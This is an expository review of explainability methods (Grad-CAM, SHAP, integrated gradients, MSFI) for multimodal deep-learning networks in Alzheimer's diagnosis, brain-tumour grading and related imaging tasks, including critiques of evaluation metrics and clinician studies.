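In *Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify people as cognitively normal, having mild cognitive impairment (MCI, which can precede dementia) or having Alzheimer's disease. They paired each of 6,479 MRI scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) with the clinical record of the nearest visit, and kept 591 scans for testing. They used another 1,703 scans from a separate collection, OASIS-3, only for testing. The clinical data have seven entries: age, sex, education, copies of the APOE4 risk gene, and scores on three cognitive tests, including the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE).

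A three-dimensional convolutional network turns the scan into 128 numbers, and a small fully connected network turns the table into 64. The first kind of fusion concatenates the two sets and passes all 192 numbers to a classifier with one hidden layer, whose ReLUs make interactions possible.

The second kind is cross-attention, in which the tokens of one input draw information from the tokens of another. Here the scan supplies the query and the table supplies the key and the value. Brima and colleagues write that this lets the network reweight the clinical information for each patient in light of the scan, but their equations don't allow it. The table enters as a single token, so the softmax runs over a single match score $s$, and the attention weight is $e^s/e^s = 1$ whatever the scan looks like. Up to constants, what remains is

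$$\mathbf{z} = \text{LayerNorm}(W_{\text{img}}\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{img}} + M\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{tab}})$$

where $\mathbf{f}_{\text{img}}$ and $\mathbf{f}_{\text{tab}}$ are the outputs of the two branches, and $W_{\text{img}}$ and $M$ are learned matrices. The network simply adds the two inputs. Interactions can still arise in the LayerNorm, which rescales the sum to a standard spread, and in the classifier. But the study really compares concatenating with adding.

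The table below gives the results for the three-group task. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores separate the groups, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

| Input | ADNI: AUC | ADNI: correct | OASIS-3: AUC | OASIS-3: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical table only | 0.879 | 76.0% | 0.798 | 62.2% |
| Scan only | 0.764 | 56.7% | 0.910 | 80.5% |
| Both, concatenation | 0.850 | 65.3% | 0.909 | 81.3% |
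| Both, cross-attention | 0.855 | 67.7% | 0.874 | 74.6% |

On ADNI, combining the scan with the table gave worse results than the table alone. The OASIS-3 percentages are misleadingly high because 77.7% of those scans come from normal people. Labelling every scan "normal" would beat the cross-attention network. However, cross-attention had the highest AUC on both collections for telling MCI from Alzheimer's (0.861 and 0.806). Brima and colleagues also warn that the MMSE is close to the diagnostic process, so a network that relies on it may partly be reproducing the diagnosis.

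### The same three people under each network

The researchers explain the scan with Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, and the table with SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, usually with other patients' data as the baseline. For each network, they show the same three people from ADNI, one healthy, one with MCI and one with Alzheimer's. The scan-only network classified all three as normal. Both fused networks classified the MCI and Alzheimer's patients correctly but misclassified the healthy person as having MCI.

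According to the paper, the heatmaps changed along with the predictions, and Score-CAM's heatmaps were coarser. The text doesn't name any highlighted brain regions, so readers can't tell what the networks relied on.

Some of the difference may be trivial, because maps for two classes can differ even within one network. If these maps explain the predicted class, as the SHAP charts do, then the Alzheimer's patient's map is for "normal" in the scan-only network and for "Alzheimer's" in the fused ones. The two fused networks are easier to compare because they predicted the same class as each other for all three people. Their SHAP charts still differed, which Brima and colleagues attribute to the fusion mechanism. That may be right, but the networks were trained separately, and two training runs of the same design can also produce different charts. Retraining each design several times would show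 how much of the difference comes from fusion.

The evidence for the table is firmer than for the heatmaps. MMSE was the most important entry in both collections, and SHAP and integrated gradients ranked the seven entries almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.96. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of seven entries gives a correlation of 0.96. The heatmaps have no comparable measurement.

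An explanation would be most useful for the misclassified healthy person. Finding out whether something in the scan or a test score led the fused networks to the wrong classification requires comparing the heatmap with the SHAP chart.

### Why a red region and a SHAP value don't compare

The heatmaps and SHAP values are in different units. The heatmaps show normalised activation, with each map's colours on its own scale, so the colours cannot be converted into SHAP values. SHAP values for a low MMSE score reach about 7. No probability can change by 7, so these values must refer to the class score before the softmax, where a rise of 7 multiplies the odds of that class by about 1,100.

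SHAP also measures from a baseline, and Grad-CAM++ has none. Suppose the Alzheimer's score is $a + b$, where $a$ comes from the scan and $b$ from a memory test. A patient has $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, and the average person in the reference group has $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0$. SHAP gives the memory test a value of 2. A Grad-CAM++ map shows the full 1 for the scan and, after rescaling, colours it bright red. But the patient's scan adds only 0.1 more to the score than the average person's scan, which would produce nearly the same red spot.

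SHAP and Grad-CAM++ explain different quantities. SHAP values can be negative, and they add up to the difference between the patient's score and the baseline score. A Grad-CAM++ map shows only positive evidence, and its values don't add up to a difference in scores. If SHAP varies the table while the scan stays fixed, it divides up only the change that the table causes, so even perfect SHAP values for the table wouldn't show how much the scan contributed.

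### What a common method would need

Brima and colleagues propose using integrated gradients for both inputs as a next step. This would put the attributions in the same units, provided that both sets refer to the same class score and come from one joint calculation, so that they add up to a single difference in that score. The choice of baseline would still affect the result. In the example, a baseline of zero for both inputs gives attributions of 1 and 2, while using the average person as the baseline gives 0.1 and 2. The memory test's share rises from 67% to 95%, although the method, network and patient are the same.

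The average healthy person is a reasonable baseline for tabular data, but a baseline for a scan is harder to choose. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, point out that zero intensity in an MRI scan represents non-brain tissue or an artefact, not a neutral brain, and that using mean intensities is an ad hoc choice. An average of many healthy scans would at least be consistent with the tabular baseline, though it would be blurrier than any real scan.

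Pölsterl, Aigner and Wachinger (2021) made a joint calculation of this kind in *Scalable, Axiomatic Explanations of Deep Alzheimer's Diagnosis from Heterogeneous Data*. They estimated Shapley values for a network that takes clinical data and the surface of the left hippocampus, a structure important for memory, represented as 1,024 points in space. Their baseline for a clinical entry is zero. For a surface point, zero would be the origin of the coordinate system, which has no anatomical meaning, so they use the matching point on a hull that encloses every hippocampus in the data. All the Shapley values share one unit and one total, which allows a comparison between the inputs that a heatmap and a separate SHAP chart could not support. They found that the shape of the hippocampus was very important for a few patients, while for most it mattered about as much as the clinical markers.

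The shape's share still depends on the baselines. The hull is larger than any patient's hippocampus, so the shape values are relative to an oversized one, and using an average hippocampus instead might give the shape a smaller share. Pölsterl and colleagues checked their approximation against exact Shapley values on toy shapes of 16 points, but this doesn't test the choice of baseline. The rank correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.54 for random sampling with the same amount of computation and 0.32 for occlusion.

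### NeuroAlign: masking one input at a time

*NeuroAlign* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses one procedure for four unlike inputs, all derived from brain imaging. Two are tables of correlations in activity between 164 brain regions, one over the whole session (static connectivity) and one over short windows (dynamic connectivity). The other two are three-dimensional maps, one of slow fluctuations in activity and one of how water diffuses through the tissue. The network distinguished MCI from normal cognition with 82.5% accuracy on ADNI, compared with 69.0% for the best single input, static connectivity.

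Their method, Synergistic Activation Mapping, applies Score-CAM's masking to one input at a time. For example, it masks the diffusion input with each feature map from that input's branch in turn, leaving the other three inputs unchanged. For each mask, it runs the whole network and records the probability of the class. It then normalises these probabilities and uses them as weights to sum the masks.

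Keeping the other inputs in place is an advantage because the map then shows an input's role within the fused network. But normalising the weights makes the maps unreliable for comparing inputs. If the network ignores the diffusion input and gives a patient a probability of 0.8, every masked version also yields 0.8. If the weights must add up to 1, all the masks get equal weight, and their average can look as informative as any other map. The recorded probabilities would have revealed the problem, since they all equal the unmasked 0.8. Masking one input at a time also can't isolate interactions between inputs, which requires masking two together.

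With dynamic connectivity as the only input, the highlighted connections lay mainly in the cerebellum and in parietal and temporal areas. In the fused network, they shifted towards the posterior cingulate cortex and the precuneus, parts of the default mode network, which is most active at rest. Shen and colleagues compared their regional scores with those from Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, applied to four separately trained single-input networks. Their scores are higher in every region listed, but all the scores are normalised, so higher doesn't mean more accurate.

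The paper's lists of main regions also conflict. One names the thalamus, the middle insula and the supplementary motor area for static connectivity in the fused network, but the comparison table marks all three as not prominent for that input and gives the inferior cerebellum the top score. Shen and colleagues describe the maps as qualitative, not validated biomarkers, which is fair, since they didn't test whether the maps were faithful.

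### Grad-CAM on genes

Hu, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable multimodal fusion networks reveal mechanisms of brain cognition*, combined brain connectivity with genetic data from people aged 8 to 21. They trained a network to distinguish people who scored in the top fifth on a test of reading and mathematics from those in the bottom fifth. One convolutional branch receives a grid of connections between 264 brain regions, and the other receives a list of 750 genetic variants. Training rewards each branch for predicting the right group and for agreeing with the other branch, an approach called collaborative learning. According to the training objective as written, each branch makes its own prediction. The branches therefore influence each other during training, but changing a person's genetic data afterwards wouldn't change the saliency map for their brain data.

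The network classified 75.0% of the test cases correctly, compared with 72.3% for a network that concatenates the inputs. The two groups contain about 340 people, and 15% of them were used for testing, so the difference is one or two people per test set.

Hu and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to each branch and sharpen the result by multiplying it with a finer gradient map. Grad-CAM transfers poorly from photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, to connectivity grids, where rows are neighbours only because of the order in which the regions were listed. The brain branch shrinks its grid to 11 by 11 cells, each covering about 24 by 24 connections, and the gene branch shrinks its list to 15 cells of about 50 variants. At that depth, Grad-CAM gives one value to each cell, and only the finer map can distinguish between the connections or variants within it.

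For the high-scoring group, the maps highlighted connections of three regions at the back of the brain that help process visual information, and genes involved in signalling between neurons. For the low-scoring group, they highlighted more connections but no hubs, and genes related to brain development. The researchers checked these results against the literature and a database of gene functions. But they had chosen the 750 variants for their links to gene activity in the brain, so even a random selection from the list might point to brain functions. They also suggest that the visual regions become active first and others follow, but correlations over a whole scan don't show the order in which regions become active.

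### "It highlights the hippocampus, so it is right"

Papers in this field usually defend a saliency map by checking it against the literature. Pölsterl and colleagues, for example, call one patient's diagnosis likely trustworthy because the important points lay in a part of the hippocampus known to shrink in Alzheimer's. *Not Only Grey Matter* (2025), which introduces an Alzheimer's network for MRI, gene and clinical data, claims most boldly that the overlap between its Grad-CAM maps and known disease regions "confirms the network's diagnostic fidelity". Brima and colleagues note that this network's performance dropped substantially across cohorts.

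This argument assumes that the map shows where the network's evidence came from. Siegel and colleagues tested that assumption on about 45,000 brain scans. They trained networks to predict measurements of single brain regions, after removing the variation that each measurement shared with the rest of the brain. Deleting the region from the scans made the predictions nearly worthless, which confirmed that the evidence was there. For a network predicting the volume of the hippocampus, standard Grad-CAM ranked the hippocampus among the top three regions in only 6% of cases. Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer raised this to 65%, but for the caudate, another deep structure, the same change lowered the figure from 84% to 8%. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of a scan, found the right region in at least 99% of cases for both. These were single-input networks and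 plain Grad-CAM, so the figures don't carry over directly to Grad-CAM++ in a fused network. They do show that when the hippocampus is missing from a map, this is weak evidence that the network ignored it.

Even a map that marks the right place doesn't show what the network measures there. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks on ADNI scans after skull-stripping, the removal of everything but the brain. Accuracy was 81.6%, and it stayed between 78.1% and 81.6% when they reduced the scans to pure black and white, which erases the contrast between grey and white matter. They conclude that the networks relied mainly on volume and on the brain outline that skull-stripping creates. Their heatmaps are consistent with this, but they come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which Siegel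 and colleagues found prone to false highlights and suspect of favouring high-contrast edges. The black-and-white result doesn't depend on any heatmap. The outline is informative, since brains shrink in Alzheimer's, but a doctor who sees red near the hippocampus will probably assume that the network detected something more specific. Brima and colleagues also use skull-stripped ADNI scans.

The list of "known" regions is also a loose standard. *Quantitative Evaluation of the Saliency Map for Alzheimer's Disease Classifier* (2024) objects to judging maps mainly by the hippocampus, because the disease has several subtypes and researchers don't agree on its cause. *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns* (2022) measures the overlap between heatmaps and a map compiled from many earlier imaging studies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best heatmaps scored 0.50 to 0.55. This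 score is more rigorous than a visual impression, but it still measures plausibility.

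## Four MRI sequences of a brain tumour: sixteen methods tested

A brain tumour makes a better test of saliency methods than Alzheimer's disease, because a doctor can outline the tumour on the scan, while researchers disagree about which regions a heatmap for Alzheimer's should highlight. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) used such outlines in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* to compare sixteen saliency methods on a network that classifies gliomas, tumours of the brain's supporting cells, as lower-grade or high-grade. The grade matters for treatment and for the patient's outlook.

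Each patient has four MRI sequences, which are scans of the same head with different scanner settings. Radiologists usually read anatomy from T1 and disease from T2. T1C is a T1 scan with a contrast agent, and FLAIR is similar to T2 but suppresses the signal from fluid. Jin and colleagues call the sequences modalities, so their measures have "modality" in the name. The scans come from BraTS 2020, a public collection of 369 patients, 293 of whom have high-grade tumours. The network has six three-dimensional convolutional layers. It graded 87.8% of tumours correctly on average over five training runs, each with a different fifth of the patients held out.

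### Why Grad-CAM colours all four scans alike

The network uses input-level fusion, so the four scans enter as channels of one stack. At every position, filter $k$ of the first layer computes

$$A^k = \text{ReLU}\Big(b_k + \sum_{m=1}^{4} w_{k,m} * x_m\Big)$$

where $x_m$ is the scan of sequence $m$, $w_{k,m}$ holds the filter's weights for that sequence, $*$ stands for the sliding multiplication and $b_k$ is a constant. If T1C contributes 3 and FLAIR contributes 2 at some position, the later layers receive a 5. They would receive the same 5 if all of it had come from FLAIR. Grad-CAM's backward pass stops at a deep convolutional layer, well after this sum, where one grid serves all four scans. (In the breast cancer network MDL-IIA, each image had its own branch and therefore its own map.) To score Grad-CAM alongside the other methods, Jin and colleagues copied its single map onto all four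 sequences.

Methods that explain the output in terms of the input voxels, the three-dimensional pixels of a scan, can give each sequence its own map. The slope for a T1C voxel is calculated using the filter weights for T1C, and occlusion can cover a patch in one sequence while leaving the other three unchanged. Two more of the sixteen methods still gave one map for all four sequences. One of them, Kernel SHAP, did so only because of its implementation, which used the same set of regions for every sequence.

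Ten of the methods use gradients or a variant of them. They include Guided Backpropagation, which lets only positive signals pass back through the ReLUs, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, as well as methods described in earlier sections. Deconvolution changes the backward pass in a similar way to Guided Backpropagation. DeepLift compares the scan with a baseline in a single backward pass, and Gradient SHAP averages gradients to approximate Shapley values. The other six methods alter the scan and measure how the output changes. Feature ablation blanks irregular regions, feature permutation fills them with values from other scans, and LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies. The remaining three are occlusion, Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling.

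### Does the map rank the sequences correctly?

Neurosurgeons told the researchers that they don't treat the four sequences equally. One put 90% of the reading time on T1C. A useful heatmap should therefore show which sequence mattered most to the network, and the first measure tests this. It starts from a Shapley value for each sequence $m$:

$$\varphi_m = \sum_{c \subseteq \mathcal{M}\setminus\{m\}} \frac{|c|!\,(M-|c|-1)!}{M!}\,\big(v(c \cup \{m\}) - v(c)\big)$$

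Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of $M = 4$ sequences, $c$ is any selection of them that leaves out $m$, and $v(c)$ is the network's accuracy on the test set when only the sequences in $c$ are present and zeros replace the others. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the sequences in $c$ come before $m$. It is 1/4 when $c$ is empty or contains all three other sequences, and 1/12 otherwise. Four sequences have only 16 possible selections, so this calculation can be exact.

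The researchers then added up the positive heatmap values in each sequence, ranked the sequences by these totals, and compared this ranking with the one given by the Shapley values. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs (six here). Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Swapping two neighbours gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

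Gradient times input agreed best, with an average of 0.87. Guided Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation followed with 0.81 and 0.80, and feature ablation came last with 0.27. Differences of a few hundredths probably mean little. Five training runs, each giving one value, would produce the average of 0.87 and its standard deviation of 0.16 if three rankings were perfect and two had one swap.

The reference ranking is also an imperfect standard because it describes the network's accuracy over a whole test set, while a heatmap explains the prediction for one patient. If FLAIR decided a particular case, a faithful map would disagree with the reference and lose points. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here, because calling every tumour high-grade would be right for 79% of the patients. If the network does that when all four scans are blank, the Shapley values divide only about 8 percentage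 points of accuracy among the four sequences.

### Does the map find the tumour?

Modality-specific feature importance (MSFI) measures location. For each sequence, it takes the share of the heatmap that falls inside the tumour's outline, then averages the shares with the sequences' importance as weights:

$$\text{MSFI} = \frac{\sum_m \varphi_m\, r_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}, \qquad r_m = \frac{\sum_{i \in L_m} S_m^i}{\sum_i S_m^i}$$

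$S_m^i$ is the heatmap's value at voxel $i$ of sequence $m$, $L_m$ is the region inside the outline, and the weights $\varphi_m$ lie between 0 and 1. For the real scans, Jin and colleagues recalculated the weights by blanking only the tumour in each sequence instead of the whole scan. MSFI runs from 0 to 1.

MSFI is meant to reward both the right location and the right ranking of sequences, but it hardly tests the ranking. For example, if T1C has a weight of 0.8 and FLAIR 0.2, a heatmap might have a total of 10 on T1C, with 6 inside the tumour, and a total of 100 on FLAIR, with 50 inside. MSFI is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58, even though the heatmap gives FLAIR ten times as much as T1C, which has the larger weight. Multiplying the whole T1C map by 100 would correct the ranking but leave the score at 0.58, because 600/1,000 is the same share as 6/10. In the study's own results, MSFI had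 a correlation of 0.96 with the share of the heatmap inside the tumour, a measure that ignores the weights.

A useless heatmap of one uniform colour would score 0.01 for a tumour of 90 millilitres, because the tumour fills 1% of the scan. Each scan is a box of 240 by 240 by 155 voxels of one cubic millimetre, or almost nine litres, much of it empty space around the head.

A low MSFI score on real scans is still ambiguous, because the network may have used tissue outside the tumour. MSFI therefore measures plausibility there. To measure faithfulness, the researchers needed a network known to use specific evidence.

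### A network that relies on one sequence

A generative network produced flat, synthetic brain images with round tumours for the lower grade and irregular ones for the high grade. The tumour's shape always matched the correct grade in T1C, matched it in 70% of cases in FLAIR, and carried no information about it in T1 and T2. A classifier trained on these images reached 95.7% accuracy, and it could have learned from T1C, FLAIR or both.

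To find out what the classifier had learned, Jin and colleagues made the T1C and FLAIR sequences contradict each other. The classifier's accuracy was 0.99 when T1C always showed the right shape and FLAIR the wrong one, and 0 when they reversed this. Because the classifier followed T1C almost every time, they set the importance of T1C to 1 and that of the other sequences to 0. With these weights, MSFI is the share of the T1C heatmap inside the tumour.

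An accuracy of 0 doesn't quite prove that the classifier ignored FLAIR. If T1C contributes +3 or −3 to the score and FLAIR +1 or −1, T1C always determines its sign, although FLAIR still changes the score. This matters little, because a weight of 0 means the FLAIR heatmap doesn't count. The tumour outline is a bigger problem. The edge shows whether a tumour is round or irregular, and the pixels just outside it are as informative as those just inside. A faithful heatmap may colour both and lose points for the pixels outside. The researchers also smoothed every heatmap, which spreads colour across the edge.

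### Good rankings, poor locations

The table gives the averages for all sixteen methods, ordered by their score on the synthetic images. The last column shows the results of a removal test on the real scans. The researchers blanked the parts of each scan in order, starting with the part the map ranked most important, and measured how much faster accuracy fell than with a random order. A value of 0 in this column means the map did no better than random. Higher is better in every column. A dash means that the method gives no separate maps to rank.

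| Method | Ranking of sequences | MSFI, real scans | MSFI, synthetic images | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Gradient times input | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| DeepLift | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
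| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Feature ablation | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Kernel SHAP | – | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Feature permutation | – | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Deconvolution | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
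| Grad-CAM | – | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Most methods that can rank the sequences did so fairly well, but on average none put even half of the T1C heatmap inside the synthetic tumour. Both can be true because a ranking uses only each heatmap's total. Deconvolution could give T1C the highest total while scattering its heatmap across the brain. A doctor could therefore learn something from such a map about which scan mattered, but be misled about where in that scan to look.

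Guided Backpropagation scores highest on the synthetic images, at 0.49, but its maps change suspiciously little when a network's weights are scrambled. DeepLift scores highest on the real scans but less than half as much on the synthetic ones. LIME scores highest on the removal test but is close to last at locating the synthetic tumour. A saliency method chosen for its score on a single test could easily fail another.

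Grad-CAM scored 0.04 on real scans, far below the second-lowest score of 0.23. Part of the gap may come from blur rather than a wrong location. A highlighted block twice as wide as the tumour in each direction has eight times its volume, so at most an eighth of the block can lie inside the tumour. Copying one map onto all four sequences adds a problem that MSFI doesn't measure, since the map is just as strong on a sequence that the network didn't use.

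### Six neurosurgeons and the wrong predictions

Few researchers ask doctors about their heatmaps. Jin and colleagues found that only about one in eight of 102 papers proposing or applying explanation methods in medical imaging included a study with physicians. *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders*, a more recent review, also found very few such studies.

The researchers surveyed five neurosurgical residents and one fellow. They saw heatmaps for one scan the network had graded correctly and one it had graded wrongly, and rated how closely the highlighted areas matched their clinical judgement. SmoothGrad got the highest average rating, 0.7 out of 1, and Grad-CAM got 0.0. But the raters barely agreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. With only six raters and two scans, we can conclude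 very little from the order of the ratings.

One participant's comment shows why such ratings can't measure faithfulness. The participant gave a feature ablation map 75 out of 100 because it outlined the tumour well on FLAIR, and deducted 25 points because they thought T1C should have come first. If the network had relied on FLAIR, the participant would have penalised the map for correctly showing that.

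A heatmap would still help doctors if it looked wrong whenever the prediction was wrong. For 12 of the 16 methods, MSFI scores differed significantly between correctly and incorrectly graded scans. But the scores of the two groups overlapped so much that a doctor couldn't tell from one map whether the scan had been graded correctly.

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that high-grade tumours get higher MSFI scores than lower-grade ones whether or not the prediction is right. This alone can create a difference in scores between correct and wrong predictions. Among scans that the network called high-grade, only occlusion and feature ablation still gave significantly higher scores to correct predictions, and no method did among those it called lower-grade. Occlusion had the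 clearest gap over all scans, with a median of 0.55 for correct predictions and 0.24 for wrong ones, but even its two ranges overlapped.

### From brains to knees

The follow-up also tested whether the results carry over to another task and another kind of fusion. The second network detects tears of the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee, in three MRI series taken from different angles. Each series has its own branch, so the network uses feature-level fusion. The researchers trained five networks for each task, changing only the random starting weights.

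On the gliomas, the best methods beat random removal by about 0.5. On the knees, all twelve methods scored between −0.05 and 0.00, no better than a random map. In one knee network, removing the parts that gradient times input ranked highest did less damage than removing parts at random. Agreement with the importance of the three knee series ranged from −0.52 for the plain gradient to 0.35 for LIME and Shapley value sampling. SmoothGrad, which was the best at ranking the glioma sequences this time (0.72), scored −0.43 on the knee series.

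The methods' ranking on one task didn't significantly predict their ranking on the other. The knee network was also weaker, with an AUC of 0.79 on the test set, and differed in anatomy, data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fusion. The researchers also left Grad-CAM out of the twelve methods in the one test where it could have produced a separate map for each input, so their results don't cover maps like those of MDL-IIA.

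In a larger survey, 30 neurosurgeons agreed more about heatmap quality, with an alpha of 0.528 compared with 0.16 before, though this was still below the usual minimum of 0.667. Their ratings correlated slightly better with MSFI (0.59) than with the unweighted share of the heatmap inside the tumour (0.57), so weighting the sequences barely improved the correlation.

### What to put in place of a missing scan

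The glioma experiments use zeros in place of missing sequences when calculating the Shapley values, and in place of removed parts in the removal test. Feature ablation also fills its regions with zeros, which may give it an advantage in a test that does the same. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't agreed on a good replacement value.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the choice matters in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They tested seven saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, removing patches in order of importance and measuring the area under the network's confidence curve, where lower is better. With an extreme black value as the filler, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order 0.355, because the filler disrupted the network so much that it hardly mattered which patches were removed first. When the transformer skipped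 the removed patches instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512.

The scan's own minimum intensity was a much better filler (0.323 against 0.476). The zeros in the glioma study may be closer to this than to the extreme black, but nobody has checked. The cleanest remedy is to skip patches, which a transformer can do but a convolutional network can't. The breast network was also right only 57% of the time, and the researchers don't know whether their ranking of methods would hold for a more accurate one.

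Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods in the breast study, although it came last for location in the glioma study. Both results can be true because removal tests measure whether the red area affects the output, while MSFI measures whether it lies within an outline. A blurred map can do well on removal tests and badly on MSFI.

### Newer tests on stacked sequences

*From Classification to Clinical Trust* (Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues, 2026) addresses the blur problem. Its network also receives four stacked MRI sequences, and it distinguishes glioma from meningioma, a tumour that usually forms a distinct mass. It classified 96% of 450 test patients correctly. The feature maps at the network's deepest stage have only 4 by 4 by 4 cells, so each cell covers about 60 by 60 by 39 millimetres of the original scan, which is larger than many tumours.

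They therefore trained a second network, a decoder, to redraw the four scans from these coarse features and finer ones from earlier stages, and ran Grad-CAM through it. The peak of the resulting map fell inside the tumour in 80.2% of cases, more often than for maps from any other stage. For meningiomas, most of the ordinary maps missed the tumour. But the gradients for the new map start from the decoder's average output, not the class score, so the map may mark the tumour because it matters for redrawing the scan, whether or not it determined the diagnosis.

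In the other tests, removing what the new map ranked highest lowered the network's confidence fastest, but maps from the first stage did best when the researchers restored parts of a blank scan. The decoder doesn't undo the sum in the first layer either, so all four sequences still share one map.

Separate maps can show that a region has opposite effects in different sequences, which a single map hides. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* applies SmoothGrad to each of two sequences in a network that outlines lesions. Inside a lesion, the slopes were mostly positive for FLAIR and negative for MPRAGE, a kind of T1 scan. This makes sense because such lesions are typically bright on FLAIR and dark on T1, so brightening the spot on FLAIR supports "lesion", while brightening it on MPRAGE counts against it. Jin and colleagues set all negative values to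 zero before scoring their maps. Doing so here would have removed most of the MPRAGE map inside the lesion and left a ring around it.

### Do the heatmaps help neurosurgeons?

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, tested whether doctors make better decisions with a heatmap. The study recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents. Each received 25 BraTS scans, 18 of glioblastoma (the highest grade) and 7 of grade II or III gliomas, and 29 participants finished the set. For every scan, they gave their own answer, then saw the network's answer and could change theirs, then saw a heatmap and could change it again. The network was right on 22 of the 25 scans.

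The neurosurgeons worked with heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which had the best removal score of the sixteen methods on this network (0.33). But SmoothGrad had failed another test of faithfulness, scoring 0.03 for location on the synthetic images.

| | Alone | With the network's answer | With the heatmap as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Correct answers when the network was right (of 670) | 576 | 612 | 616 |
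| Correct answers when the network was wrong (of 89) | 50 | 42 | 43 |

Seeing the network's answer made a significant difference (p = 0.002), but seeing the heatmap didn't (p = 0.35). After seeing the network's answer, the neurosurgeons changed 44 of 759 decisions, always to agree with it; 36 of these changes were improvements and 8 were mistakes. A second look at the scan can't explain this pattern, because it would also have led to some changes away from the network's answer. The heatmap led to 13 more changes, 9 for the better and 4 for the worse. Even with both aids, the neurosurgeons were no more accurate than the network alone, which scored 88%.

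A good explanation should help when the network is wrong, but the study includes only three such scans. On one of them, every neurosurgeon made the same "error" as the network at every stage. Jin and colleagues suspect that the official grade may be wrong, because the tumour looks like a glioblastoma. The other two scans had 30 readers each. On each scan, the number of correct answers fell from 25 to 21 when readers saw the network's wrong answer. The heatmap then raised it to 23 on one scan and lowered it to 20 on the other.

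The heatmap ratings also did not clearly separate correct predictions from wrong ones. The two lowest-rated maps, at 3.1 and 3.9 out of 10, belonged to correct predictions, and two of the three errors came next with 4.1 and 5.1. One of the two lowest-rated maps was for the scan that the neurosurgeons found hardest, apart from the disputed one. Only 6 of 31 had graded it correctly on their own, and most of the others rejected the network's correct answer. If they had judged that answer by its map, they would have felt confirmed in their mistake.

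The order of the steps may have hidden some benefit of the heatmap. Everyone saw it last, after committing to an answer twice, and people are often reluctant to change their minds again. It would have been fairer to show a random half of the participants the heatmap together with the network's answer. The participants also had no patient information beyond the scans, and none of them were radiologists.

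In interviews, several neurosurgeons said the maps had helped them notice small second tumours they might have missed. They were most interested in an explanation when they disagreed with the network, but the map showed only a location. One said the maps were "just pretty, but they didn't explain anything". The same neurosurgeon had wondered whether a red patch marked dead tissue at the centre of a tumour, then noticed more dead tissue in the temporal lobe that the map hadn't highlighted.

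## Questions about images: tracing relevance through attention layers

In visual question answering, a network receives a photograph and a question about it, then chooses an answer. The question determines which part of the photograph is relevant. Four MRI sequences of the same head can share a single heatmap, even if it doesn't distinguish between them, but a photograph and a question have no common spatial grid. A full explanation would score the regions of the image and the words of the question, and show how the network connected them.

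### Grad-CAM when one input is a question

Selvaraju and colleagues tried Grad-CAM on questions about images when they introduced the method. In the network they explain, a convolutional branch turns the photograph into 1,024 numbers, and a recurrent branch, which processes the words one after another, turns the question into another 1,024. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and fully connected layers then choose among 1,000 answers. Grad-CAM propagates the gradient of one answer's score back to the last convolutional layer of the image branch.

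The same photograph gives a different map for each answer. In one example from Selvaraju and colleagues, which asks about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" marks the red lower part, the map for "yellow" marks the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" marks the whole hydrant. A different question also changes the map, because the network multiplies the two lists, so the question helps to set the weight of every feature map.

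The question gets no map, because its branch has no convolutional layer. This matters in another example, where the question is what a person is hitting. One version of the network answered "tennis ball", although its map didn't mark the ball. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the network answered from context, and warn that such a model might be risky in practice. A map of the image alone can't show how much of that context came from the word "hitting".

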